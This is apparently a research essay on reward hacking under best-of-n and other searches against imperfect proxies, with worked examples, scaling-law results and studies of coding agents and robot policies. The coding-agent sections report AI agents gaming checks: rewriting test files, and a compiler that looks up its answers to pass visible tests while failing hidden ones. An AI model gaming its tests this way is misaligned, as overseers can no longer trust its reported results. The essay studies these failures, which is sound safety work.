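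Breadth can also be measured by a policy's distance from its starting point, on the theory that a policy farther away has had more opportunity to exploit errors. Wahi shows that distance limits the gap only under an extra assumption, which he calls an error envelope. This is a function that gives an upper bound on the gap for policies at each KL divergence from the base policy. If this bound is known, keeping a policy close to the base keeps its gap below the bound. But the bound may be far above the gaps that actually occur, so we can't use it to tell which of two methods is more exploitable.

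In an example with three possible outputs, all three have a true reward of 0, but the proxy mistakenly gives the second a reward of 1. The proxy gap is therefore the probability of the second output.

| Policy | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | KL divergence from base (nats) | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Distant policy | 0.700 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.280 | 0.150 |
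| Nearby policy | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.400 |

Suppose one method can produce only the base policy and the distant policy, while another can produce only the base policy and the nearby one. The first method can move about 20 times as far in KL, but its largest gap is the 1/3 that the base policy already had. The second reaches a gap of 0.4 while barely moving, because the nearby policy shifts probability towards the error and the distant one shifts it away. The true reward is 0 throughout, so nothing gets worse for the designer, and Wahi presents the example only as evidence about the gap.

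If the proxy's error on single outputs varies within a range of width $M$, a standard inequality shows that a policy at KL divergence $d$ from the base policy can change the gap by at most $M\sqrt{d/2}$. In the example $M$ is 1, so the limit is 0.37 for the distant policy, which lowered the gap by 0.18, and 0.08 for the nearby policy, which raised it by 0.07.

The amount of editing is an even worse measure than KL, because a short instruction can change a model's behaviour substantially and a long one may hardly affect it. In a production system that Wahi describes, an automatic search revised a prompt to use vocabulary that an LLM judge scored higher. The pass rate for the model's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision at identifying defects didn't change.

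### Where the candidates come from

In best-of-n sampling, every candidate comes from the same distribution, so the thousandth is on average no more unusual than the first. People rarely search this way. In *Don't Over-Optimize Things*, Cotton-Barratt (2022) imagines an executive, Alice, who is going to be late for a meeting in a nearby city and asks her assistant, Bob, to get her there as fast as possible. Bob first thinks of a taxi, which would take about 90 minutes, and a train, which would take 100 minutes including the wait and the travel at each end.

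Bob then keeps looking. A helicopter would take 65 minutes, and a driver willing to break the speed limit would take 60. Speeding to the helipad would cut the helicopter route to 57 minutes. Eventually he considers a private jet that takes off from the street outside, so that Alice can jump out with a skydiving instructor and land on the hotel roof.

Alice's instruction works well for choosing between a taxi and a train, the choice she had in mind when she gave it. Both are legal, affordable and fairly safe, so they differ mostly in how long they take. Cotton-Barratt explains that Bob thought of these options first because they are common, and that they are common because they are often good choices. Through experience, other people had already screened them for the things Alice forgot to mention, but nobody had screened the street take-off in this way.

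Bob's search therefore widened in two ways. He examined more options, and the new ones were of a kind for which travel time was a bad proxy. If he had asked fifty taxi firms for their fastest time, he would have examined far more options with hardly any risk of choosing a skydive.

One reader of the essay objected that a longer search might also have led Bob to a better idea, such as having Alice join the introductions by video while a driver brought her at a safe speed. That's fair, since some unusual options are unusually good. But if Bob kept ranking his options by arrival time, he would still choose the helicopter over the video call.

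### Which kind of breadth each claim needs

The claim that a more capable system has more ways to cheat is about reach. The results on larger policy sets support it only by showing that more reversals or larger gaps may exist. They don't show that any particular search will find them.

The claim that a system will eventually hit on an exploit if it tries often enough depends on sampled breadth, and on the exploit being within reach and not too improbable. For independent draws from a fixed model, the chance of finding the exploit can then be calculated from its probability on each draw and the number of draws. The calculation is less simple for the coding agents that Zhao and colleagues studied, because each extra search step also involves choosing which earlier program to revise.

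Diversity matters for the argument that exploits are strange and that a search of ordinary solutions would miss them. The candidates must also depart from the behaviour on which the designers checked the proxy. A hundred conventional compilers with different designs might contain no exploit.

Reach, sampled breadth and diversity all affect whether the pool contains an exploit. Whether the system ends up using that exploit also depends on selection strength. A response picked at random from 10,000 of the base policy's responses is as likely to be an exploit as a single sampled response. Exploits become more common than that only if the selection favors high scores.

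## Why picking the best of many favours the proxy's errors

A search that examines more candidates is more likely to come across an exploit, and it is easy to conclude that the true reward must eventually suffer. The full argument has five steps:

1. Each candidate's proxy reward is its true reward plus an error.
2. The error differs from one candidate to another.
3. The more candidates a search draws, the larger the largest error among them is likely to be.
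4. Picking the highest proxy reward favours candidates with large positive errors.
5. With enough candidates, the true reward therefore falls.

The first step is true by definition, because "error" means the difference between the two rewards. The next three usually hold. But the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because whether the true reward falls depends on how common very large errors are and which candidates have them.

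### Errors that do no harm

A proxy's errors matter only if they change the ranking of responses. A constant error doesn't change it, and even errors that differ widely may not. For example, if a proxy gives every response exactly half its true reward, the best response has the most negative error but still ranks first.

Pass-or-fail scorers are another exception, because a hack can't outscore a correct answer. In a puzzle like the one Khalifa and colleagues used, the proxy reward is 1 for any response that passes the test. Suppose 20% of the model's responses are correct, 1% are hacks that pass, and best-of-n breaks ties at random. With 10 samples, it returns a correct answer 86% of the time and a hack 4% of the time. With 100 samples, the figures are 95% and 5%. Both become more common, but the ratio of correct answers to hacks stays at 20 to 1.

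The same rule gives a worse result on a harder puzzle. If only 0.1% of responses are correct and 1% are hacks, best-of-1,000 returns a hack about 91% of the time. The share of correct answers still rises from 0.1% to 9%, so the wider search raises the true reward even though it makes reward hacking the usual outcome.

### The optimiser's curse

The middle steps of the argument also apply to ordinary decisions. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider someone who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning their errors average zero, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate. Overestimating an option makes it more likely to be chosen, so the chosen option's estimate is more likely to be too high.

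When three options have the same true value and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the average overestimate is about 2 standard deviations, according to the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

But a person can be disappointed without having chosen badly. In this example the options are equally good, so no other choice would have been better. When the options differ, the disappointment shrinks and the choice improves. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the person picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are two standard deviations apart, those figures are 0.21 and 92%. These results come from Smith and Winkler's correction (2007), since a mistake in the original paper's simulation led it to understate the disappointment.

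The usual remedy is a Bayesian adjustment, which moves each noisy estimate towards what the person would have expected without it. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the person expected the same of every option, their order doesn't change, so the person makes the same choice but expects less from it. The choice can change only if some estimates should be discounted more than others. That is likely with a reward model, which has probably seen few strange responses in training and is less reliable on them.

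Yudkowsky called the combination of this result and Goodhart's law *Goodhart's Curse*. He imagines people trying to convey their values to a powerful AI, which ends up with an approximation of those values. Even if the approximation is locally unbiased, optimising it will favour outcomes that it overvalues. Smith and Winkler's decision-maker compares a few options that somebody has already assessed, whereas a powerful optimiser also considers outcomes that nobody has checked.

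### Growing overestimates and rising true reward

The forum post *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* describes a case in which the argument's conclusion fails even though every step holds. A candidate's true reward and its error are independent, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy reward is their sum.

By symmetry, a high score is on average half true reward and half error. The scores have variance 2, so the expected highest score is $\sqrt{2}\,m_n$, where $m_n$ is the expected highest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected true reward of the highest-scoring candidate is half of that, or $m_n/\sqrt{2}$.

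| Candidates (n) | Winner's proxy reward | Winner's true reward | Winner's error | Highest true reward in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The overestimate grows with every row, so someone who trusted the scores would be more and more disappointed. The gap between the winner and the best candidate available grows too. But the true reward never falls, and the user is always better off with more candidates.

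Larger errors don't change this. If the errors have three times the standard deviation of the true rewards, best-of-10,000 still returns a response 1.22 standard deviations better than average. This kind of noise increases the number of samples needed for a given improvement, but it doesn't make a wide search harmful.

### Very large errors

The result changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than under a normal or exponential distribution. Suppose half of all candidates have a true reward of 1 and the rest have 0. The error is independent of the true reward and exceeds any number $x$ above 1 with probability $1/x^3$, so one candidate in a thousand has an error above 10. The winner's expected true reward is then as follows.

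| Candidates (n) | Winner's true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.54 |

A small search helps a great deal, but a very large one is hardly better than picking at random. Suppose the winner has a score of 10. It is either a good candidate with an error of 9 or a bad one with an error of 10. If errors of 9 are much more common than errors of 10, the winner is almost certainly good. If they are about equally common, we can infer very little from the score.

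The next table gives the odds that a candidate with a particular score is good, for three kinds of error.

| Distribution of the error | Odds at a score of 5 | Odds at a score of 10 | Winner's true reward as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 90 to 1 | 13,000 to 1 | approaches 1 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | levels off at 0.73 |
| Power law, as above | 2.4 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | falls back to 0.50 |

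In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) establish the same pattern for other distributions of the true reward. They call the levelling-off a weak Goodhart's law, because further optimisation is useless, and the decline a strong one, because further optimisation does harm. The effect depends on how the tails of the true reward and the error compare. If very high true rewards are more common than very large errors, the proxy stays an excellent guide even when the errors follow a power law.

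They also offer a rough rule for how selective one can safely be when errors have heavy tails, which shows how little an ordinary correlation guarantees. With a correlation of 0.99 between the proxy and the true reward, picking only from the top 14% of candidates can already be counterproductive. Picking safely from the top 1%, which is roughly what best-of-100 does, would require a correlation of 0.99995.

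*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general version. The paper considers keeping only candidates that score above a threshold and raising that threshold without limit. If the errors are independent of the true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the remaining candidates' average true reward falls back to the base policy's average. If the errors have a tail lighter than any exponential and the true reward has no upper bound, the average true reward grows without limit.

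Limiting the KL divergence doesn't rule out the bad outcome. Aouad and colleagues proved that when rewards are normally distributed, a policy can gain only a limited amount of reward for a given KL divergence. With heavy-tailed errors there is no such limit. In the power-law example, only one response in $10^{18}$ has an error above a million. A policy that raised this share to one in 100,000 would increase its average proxy reward by about 15, ten times the average error. Its KL divergence would be only 0.0003 nats, and its other responses would be no better than before. Such policies exist, but training might never find them, and Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence are more likely to both grow.

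They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat with the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also used an adversarial method to search for strings that Starling would overrate. The best one scored only about 1.9 above the average response, and it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats. This is good evidence against the heavy-tailed explanation for those two models, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings. Many proxies can't have heavy tails because they have a maximum, such as 100% for the share of tests passed.

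### Errors that depend on quality

Gao and colleagues found that true reward falls under hard optimisation against a learned reward model. If reward models have light tails, the fall must have another cause, which Kwa and colleagues think is dependence between the error and the true reward. Whatever leads a reward model to overrate some responses the most may also make those responses bad.

It isn't enough for the errors to average zero at every level of quality. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the true reward is standard normal. The scorer is exact for unusually good or bad candidates, those with a true reward above 1 or below −1. For everything in between it adds a normal error with variance 4. The very highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre candidates with lucky errors, so the average true reward stops growing. (The paper gives its limit as 0, but it is actually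 1, because the better of the mediocre candidates need slightly less luck.)

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse case, in which the proxy's errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true reward, but extreme errors are more common for worse candidates. As selection gets stricter, the expected true reward falls without limit.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) makes this distinction. In regressional Goodhart, ordinary noise makes a high score an overestimate. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with normal errors, for which the true reward keeps rising as selection gets stronger. Independent heavy-tailed errors also fit their definition, but the true reward then falls back. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches candidates for which the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it did for ordinary ones. Their example is a wind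 gauge that gives low readings once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Another example is Cotton-Barratt's executive, whose assistant ends up considering a skydive.

Selection alone is enough to cause both of these, but the other two types need somebody to act on the system. Causal Goodhart happens when the person using a measure interferes with whatever connects it to the goal, as when a teacher changes students' grades instead of teaching them more. Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals, such as the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Best-of-n only selects, but its candidates can include such actions. An agent that rewrites its test file does much the same as the teacher, and a search that keeps the highest score will keep that attempt.

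### The chance of drawing an exploit

An exploit like the rewritten test file is better described by its probability than by a smooth distribution of errors. If each draw from the base policy is an exploit with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $n$ draws miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that the pool contains at least one is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Khalifa and colleagues found that 1.2% of the passing solutions from o4-mini were hacks. If a model's responses were hacks at that rate, the chance of getting at least one would be 11% with 10 samples, just over 50% with 58, and 95% with about 250. For an exploit with a probability of one in a million, 250 samples would include it only 0.025% of the time, and an even chance would take about 690,000 samples. As a rule of thumb, an even chance of finding an exploit takes about $0.7/p$ samples, where $p$ is its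 probability in each sample.

Best-of-n returns an exploit this often only if exploits outscore every other response.

### A model with five possible answers

Wahi gives a small example that one can calculate exactly. A model can produce only five answers, and two proxies score them.

| Answer | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
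| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A scores the three common answers almost correctly but badly overrates the two rare ones. Proxy B scores every answer almost correctly except the most common one, which is worthless.

To find what best-of-n returns, arrange the answers from lowest to highest proxy reward and let $F_i$ be the probability that a single draw is answer $i$ or one that scores lower. All $n$ draws satisfy this with probability $F_i^n$. The chance that answer $i$ wins is therefore $F_i^n-F_{i-1}^n$, where $F_{i-1}$ is the value for the answer just below it. Under proxy A, for example, answer c wins with probability $0.96^n-0.80^n$. Multiplying each answer's chance by its true reward and adding up gives

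$$0.1+0.3(0.995)^n+0.5(0.96)^n-0.4(0.8)^n-0.5(0.5)^n.$$

The same method works for proxy B.

| Samples (n) | Proxy A: proxy reward | Proxy A: true reward | Proxy B: proxy reward | Proxy B: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.90 | almost 0 |
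| 32 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.90 | almost 0 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.90 | almost 0 |

Under proxy A, the true reward more than doubles by n = 8, then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. With eight samples, the search returns the best answer, c, 55% of the time. With 64, it returns c only 7% of the time, d 65% of the time and e 27% of the time. So most of the decline by n = 64 comes from d, which is neither the highest-scoring answer nor the worst one. As n grows further, the search returns e increasingly often and the true reward approaches 0.10.

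Testing proxy A on ordinary responses would reveal almost nothing wrong, because its correlation with the true reward is 0.93 over the base policy's responses and it badly overrates only 4% of them. The same test would immediately expose proxy B, which gives a score of 0.90 to the worthless answers that make up half of the base policy's responses. Under proxy B, picking the higher-scoring of just two samples already does harm, because the exploit is the model's most common answer and takes no exploration to find.

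Wahi also considers a more limited optimiser, which can shift probability only along one fixed direction and by a certain amount. Under proxy A, the limit helps, because the optimiser can't put all its probability on e and ends with a true reward of 0.60. Under proxy B, it ends with a true reward of 0.04. Restricting an optimiser protects against exploits that take a large shift in probability to reach, but does little about one that is already common.

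### The curves that best-of-n can produce

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four ways the true reward can change as n grows: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call a rise followed by a fall "reward hacking" and a fall followed by a rise "reward grokking".

A small search can be worse than either no search or a large one. Suppose half of a model's responses admit that it doesn't know, 45% are confident but wrong, and 5% are correct. Their true rewards are 0.5, 0 and 1 respectively, but the proxy ranks admissions lowest, wrong answers next and correct answers highest. The expected true reward falls from 0.30 with one sample to 0.21 with three, because a confident wrong answer is more often chosen over an admission. It then rises to 0.34 with eight samples and 0.92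 with 50, so someone who stopped testing at three would wrongly conclude that searching more widely only makes the results worse.

To work out which curve applies, Khalaf and colleagues replace each response's score by its percentile $u$ in the base policy. Let $r(u)$ be the average true reward at that percentile. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then

$$f(n)=\int_0^1 r(u)\,nu^{n-1}\,du=r(1)-\int_0^1 r'(u)\,u^n\,du.$$

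The second form, which assumes that $r$ is smooth, shows why the effect of adding samples eventually depends on the top of the ranking. When $n$ is large, $u^n$ is close to zero except at percentiles near 1. So more samples will eventually make the result worse if the true reward falls as the score approaches its maximum, and better if the true reward rises there, however poor the proxy is at lower scores.

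Their main theorem, that $f$ changes direction at most once for any bounded true reward, is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 in the bottom half of the proxy's ranking and between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and 0 everywhere else. The expected true reward under best-of-n is then 0.59 with one sample, 0.37 with three, 0.71 with 25 and 0.37 with 100, so it changes direction twice. The theorem does hold if the true reward itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

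In that case, the true reward must peak and then decline if it falls towards the very top of the ranking and the better-scoring of two samples is on average better than a single sample. Khalaf and colleagues replace the second condition with a weaker one, that the true reward rises at the very bottom of the ranking. This isn't enough, because the peak can lie below n = 1, where no real search can reach it. Wahi's proxy B meets the weaker condition, since the true reward rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over the four lowest-scoring answers before dropping to 0. But those four answers make up only half of the base policy's output, and the second sample already lowers the true reward.

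## Experiments that widen the search and keep the scorer fixed

In theory, the true reward can rise, fall or change direction as a search examines more candidates, so researchers have to measure what happens with real scorers. They need a scorer that stays the same while the search grows, and an independent way to tell how good the winners are. Paying people to judge thousands of responses costs too much, so most experiments use a substitute for human judgment.

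### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the one this "gold" model scored higher as the better response. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels, then optimised a language model against one proxy at a time and measured the gold score of its outputs. The gold score is only a model's estimate of an answer's quality, but the gold model can score any number of answers at little expense, and the proxies were trained to imitate it.

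In the best-of-n experiments, n went up to 60,000 while the policy and the proxy stayed the same, which makes this a clean test of sampled breadth. The gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, these formulas fitted the gold score's gain over the base policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

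The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score climbs, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold when $d$ is small.

The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Suppose the peak is at 4 nats, or about 150 samples per prompt. On this curve, best-of-1,000 would keep 95% of the peak gain and best-of-60,000 would keep 66%. Losing the entire gain would take about 24 million samples. Overshooting the best n by a modest factor loses little of the gain because KL grows slowly with n.

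The best-of-n formula has stronger support than a curve fitted after the fact, because Gao and colleagues chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Under reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Reinforcement learning takes a larger KL divergence than best-of-n to raise the gold score and then to lower it, but its KL divergence also increases much faster. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but reached a higher gold peak.

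Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, because with such noise the true reward keeps rising. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

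A larger policy made surprisingly little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from better answers, but the KL at which its gold score peaked and the gap between its proxy and gold scores were almost the same. In the simulated environments of Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, by contrast, larger models sometimes did abruptly worse. But Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, and they say their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately.

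They also tested the usual precaution, a KL penalty. It raised the proxy score the policy could reach at a given KL, but not the gold score, so it helped no more than stopping training earlier would have. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

All of this assumes that the proxy never changes. If developers instead trained a new one $k$ times along the way, each stage would cover a distance of $d/k$, and adding up the stages gives

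$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\ln\frac{d}{k}\right)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d+\beta\ln k).$$

The extra term, $\beta d\ln k$, is the benefit of refreshing the scorer. It comes from a calculation rather than an experiment, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same for every new proxy and that the distances add.

### The same curve without new samples

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in the gold score with methods that never sample during training. This suggests that the fall doesn't always happen because the search finds more answers that the proxy misjudges. These methods, called direct alignment algorithms, have no separate reward model. They use a fixed set of response pairs and adjust the policy to make the preferred response more probable relative to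 the rejected one, with a parameter that controls how far the policy may move.

Rafailov and colleagues used three such algorithms to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human ones. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With loose limits on KL, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The smallest models got worse almost immediately, but the largest declined little or not at all when trained with one of the algorithms, IPO.

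Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula, so the data don't favour either of Gao's formulas. These algorithms examine no new candidates, so a policy can evidently overoptimise without any increase in sampled breadth, by learning a wrong pattern from a fixed set of examples and applying it too strongly.

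### The amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues found that training the proxy on more comparisons gave better gold scores, but had no formula for the improvement. Aouad and colleagues looked for one using newer models. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they took the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192.

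This peak grew in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this fit had an $R^2$ of 0.992, but $\ln M$ reached 0.990 and a statistical test couldn't distinguish the two fits. With larger proxies and noiseless labels, the tests favoured the square root. The trend also held when random noise changed a third of the labels, although the fit was slightly worse.

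The growth is very slow whichever formula is right. Under the square-root version, another improvement as large as the one from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would require about 1.2 billion.

The theory behind the formula suggests that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. KL under best-of-n also grows with the logarithm of n, so benefiting from 100 times as many candidates would take at least about 100 times as many relevant comparisons. A wider search against the same proxy soon exhausts the proxy's information about what people prefer.

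Every prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered just two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The proxies trained on more comparisons had therefore also seen a much wider variety of prompts, and we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from the number of comparisons and how much from the variety of prompts. The peaks are also best cases, because the researchers used the gold scores to find the best n, and a developer without a gold model wouldn't know where to stop.

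### Robots with a faulty simulator

The robot experiments in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering* used a scorer with known errors, which the researchers had introduced themselves. The policy, π0.5, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robotic arm. The researchers tested it on 60 simulated cases, such as putting an apple on a plate or handing over a can of soda. Many of these required the arm to avoid obstacles or human hands.

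At each decision, the policy proposed between 1 and 75 short sequences of actions. A physics simulator predicted the result of each sequence and scored it, with equal weight on safety and progress. The robot followed the highest-scoring sequence for five steps, then chose again. In some runs, the researchers added random errors of about 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects. In others, they made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. These errors affected only the scores, not what happened when the robot moved.

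The table gives the results over all 60 cases. "Soft selection" chooses at random but favours high scores. Its columns show the setting that the study highlights for each error.

| Simulator used for scoring | Candidates | Safe completion, top scorer | Violations, top scorer | Safe completion, soft selection | Violations, soft selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% | – | – |
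| Accurate | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% | – | – |
| Arm too weak | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| Errors in position | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% | 45.8% | 8.2% |

On average, searching more widely with a faulty simulator helped a little, but less than it would have with an accurate one.

The harm appears in particular groups of tasks. When the simulated arm was too strong, safe completion on the hardest human-safety tasks fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The decline remained when the researchers ran more repetitions. In the soda task with position errors, the robot succeeded in five of ten attempts with 5 candidates and one of ten with 75. But the researchers chose these examples after seeing the results, and some groups improved again with more candidates. In the human-safety example, the predicted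 reward fell along with the outcomes, so it doesn't show the proxy rising while the true reward falls.

A more controlled test reused decisions saved from the runs with position errors. The researchers discarded every action that the simulator predicted to be unsafe, then picked the one with the best predicted progress among the first N candidates. This rule picked an actually unsafe action 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75. More candidates meant more chances for the simulator to wrongly predict that an unsafe action was safe.

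Some of that increase may come from a difference in which decisions were counted. The study left 268 decisions out of the count for N = 5 because none of the first 5 candidates looked safe. With 75 candidates, at least one always looked safe, so the count included those difficult decisions. However, unsafe actions that the simulator had missed also became more common with the other two errors, from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42, and those counts had no such exclusions.

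I am cautious about the gains from soft selection. Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so a difference of about four percentage points is only about one and a half standard errors if the episodes were independent. The best degree of softness also differed between simulator errors, and very soft selection lost most of the benefit of searching. Two of the soft-selection results even beat always taking the accurate simulator's top choice. That may be chance, or it may be because the score covers only the next five steps and is an imperfect guide to finishing the task even when the simulator is accurate.

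### Coding agents that keep searching

Best-of-n draws all its candidates from the same distribution, but a coding agent usually builds on its earlier attempts. Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of doing this on their 30 programming tasks. AIDE is the tree search from the compiler run. Linear search repeatedly revises a single program and submits the last version. Autoresearch also revises a single program but keeps whichever version has scored highest on the visible tests.

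All three methods produce one new program per step, so their sampled breadth is the same for a given number of steps. They differ in where each new program starts from and in how much the visible score influences what the agent submits.

Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking by the gap between the visible and hidden scores. Nearly every combination of agent and search method came close to a perfect visible score, but the hidden scores varied widely. For Claude Code, the gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points under all three methods. Codex got its best hidden score with tree search and its largest gap with Autoresearch. For OpenCode, tree search had the largest gap, and both single-chain methods did better.

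So branching wasn't consistently worse than following a single chain. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the search method mattered less than the model, and that weaker models had larger gaps. The worst gaps also grew with the size of the task. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

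The typical gap never reached zero for any agent, even in longer searches. It grew late in the search under AIDE and Linear but stayed flatter under Autoresearch. The worst cases persisted throughout and often became more severe.

An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, found a larger effect. Agents had up to 100 steps to speed up 43 pieces of code for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of each piece on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. The share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real improvement by 26 percentage points after 10 steps and by 58 points after 100 steps.

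The gap can grow even when the programs are improving. Suppose an agent's first program passes 20% of the visible tests and 10% of the hidden ones, and its last passes 90% and 50%. The gap has grown from 10 points to 40, but the last program is much better. The gap can never exceed the visible score, so a program that does nothing has a gap of zero. On the compiler task, some of the tree-search runs with the smallest gaps had failed to produce a working compiler.

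The gap also counts unfinished work, like the database that failed on combined queries, as reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that such failures were the most common kind and deliberate exploits were rare. When they added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work but hadn't been told the work was missing. The same change increased the gap on the compiler task by 25 points.

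They also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its developers had used different tests, so no search had optimised it against this benchmark's visible tests. It still had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs. Its own tests had contained only valid programs. A gap of that size can therefore appear without any search against the visible tests, though the median gap for tree search on the same task was 55 points.

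The researchers also have a commercial interest in the comparison between search methods. All four work at Weco AI, the company behind AIDE, and three of them helped write the paper that introduced it. I don't see obvious favouritism in the results, since their most striking example of reward hacking, the compiler that looked up its answers, came from an AIDE run. A replication by another group would still be worthwhile.

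### Populations of programs

In evolutionary search, the researcher writes a fitness function to score each candidate, and the algorithm copies the best ones with small changes, scores the copies, and repeats. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers in the field for stories of unexpected results and published 32 of the 90 submissions in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*.

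*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* sorts its stories into four groups. In one, the fitness function rewarded something other than what the experimenter wanted. In another, candidates exploited unknown bugs. In a third, the search found solutions better than the experimenter had thought possible. The same kind of search therefore produced both hacks and discoveries. The collection can't be used to estimate how common either is, because researchers sent in surprising results rather than ordinary runs.

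Newer systems use a language model to make the changes. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, gives the model some of the better programs found so far and asks for improved versions, which an automatic evaluator scores. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues ran it on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them and beat it on several.

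These searches were very wide. Each program was usually itself a time-limited search procedure that could examine millions of mathematical constructions. Diversity also seemed to help. Runs that used only the strongest language model sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper one, perhaps because the cheaper model suggested different approaches. For many of these problems, the evaluator could directly measure the desired property, such as the density of a packing, so getting a high score was nearly the same as achieving the goal.

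When the evaluator has a flaw, reusing the winners adds a risk that best-of-n doesn't have, since an exploit in one best-of-n batch has no effect on the next. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single hack with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread through the population, making the rest of the search worthless. The paper doesn't report a case of this. Its system, Vesper, has a second agent inspect each program that passes evaluation and bars suspected hacks from becoming parents.

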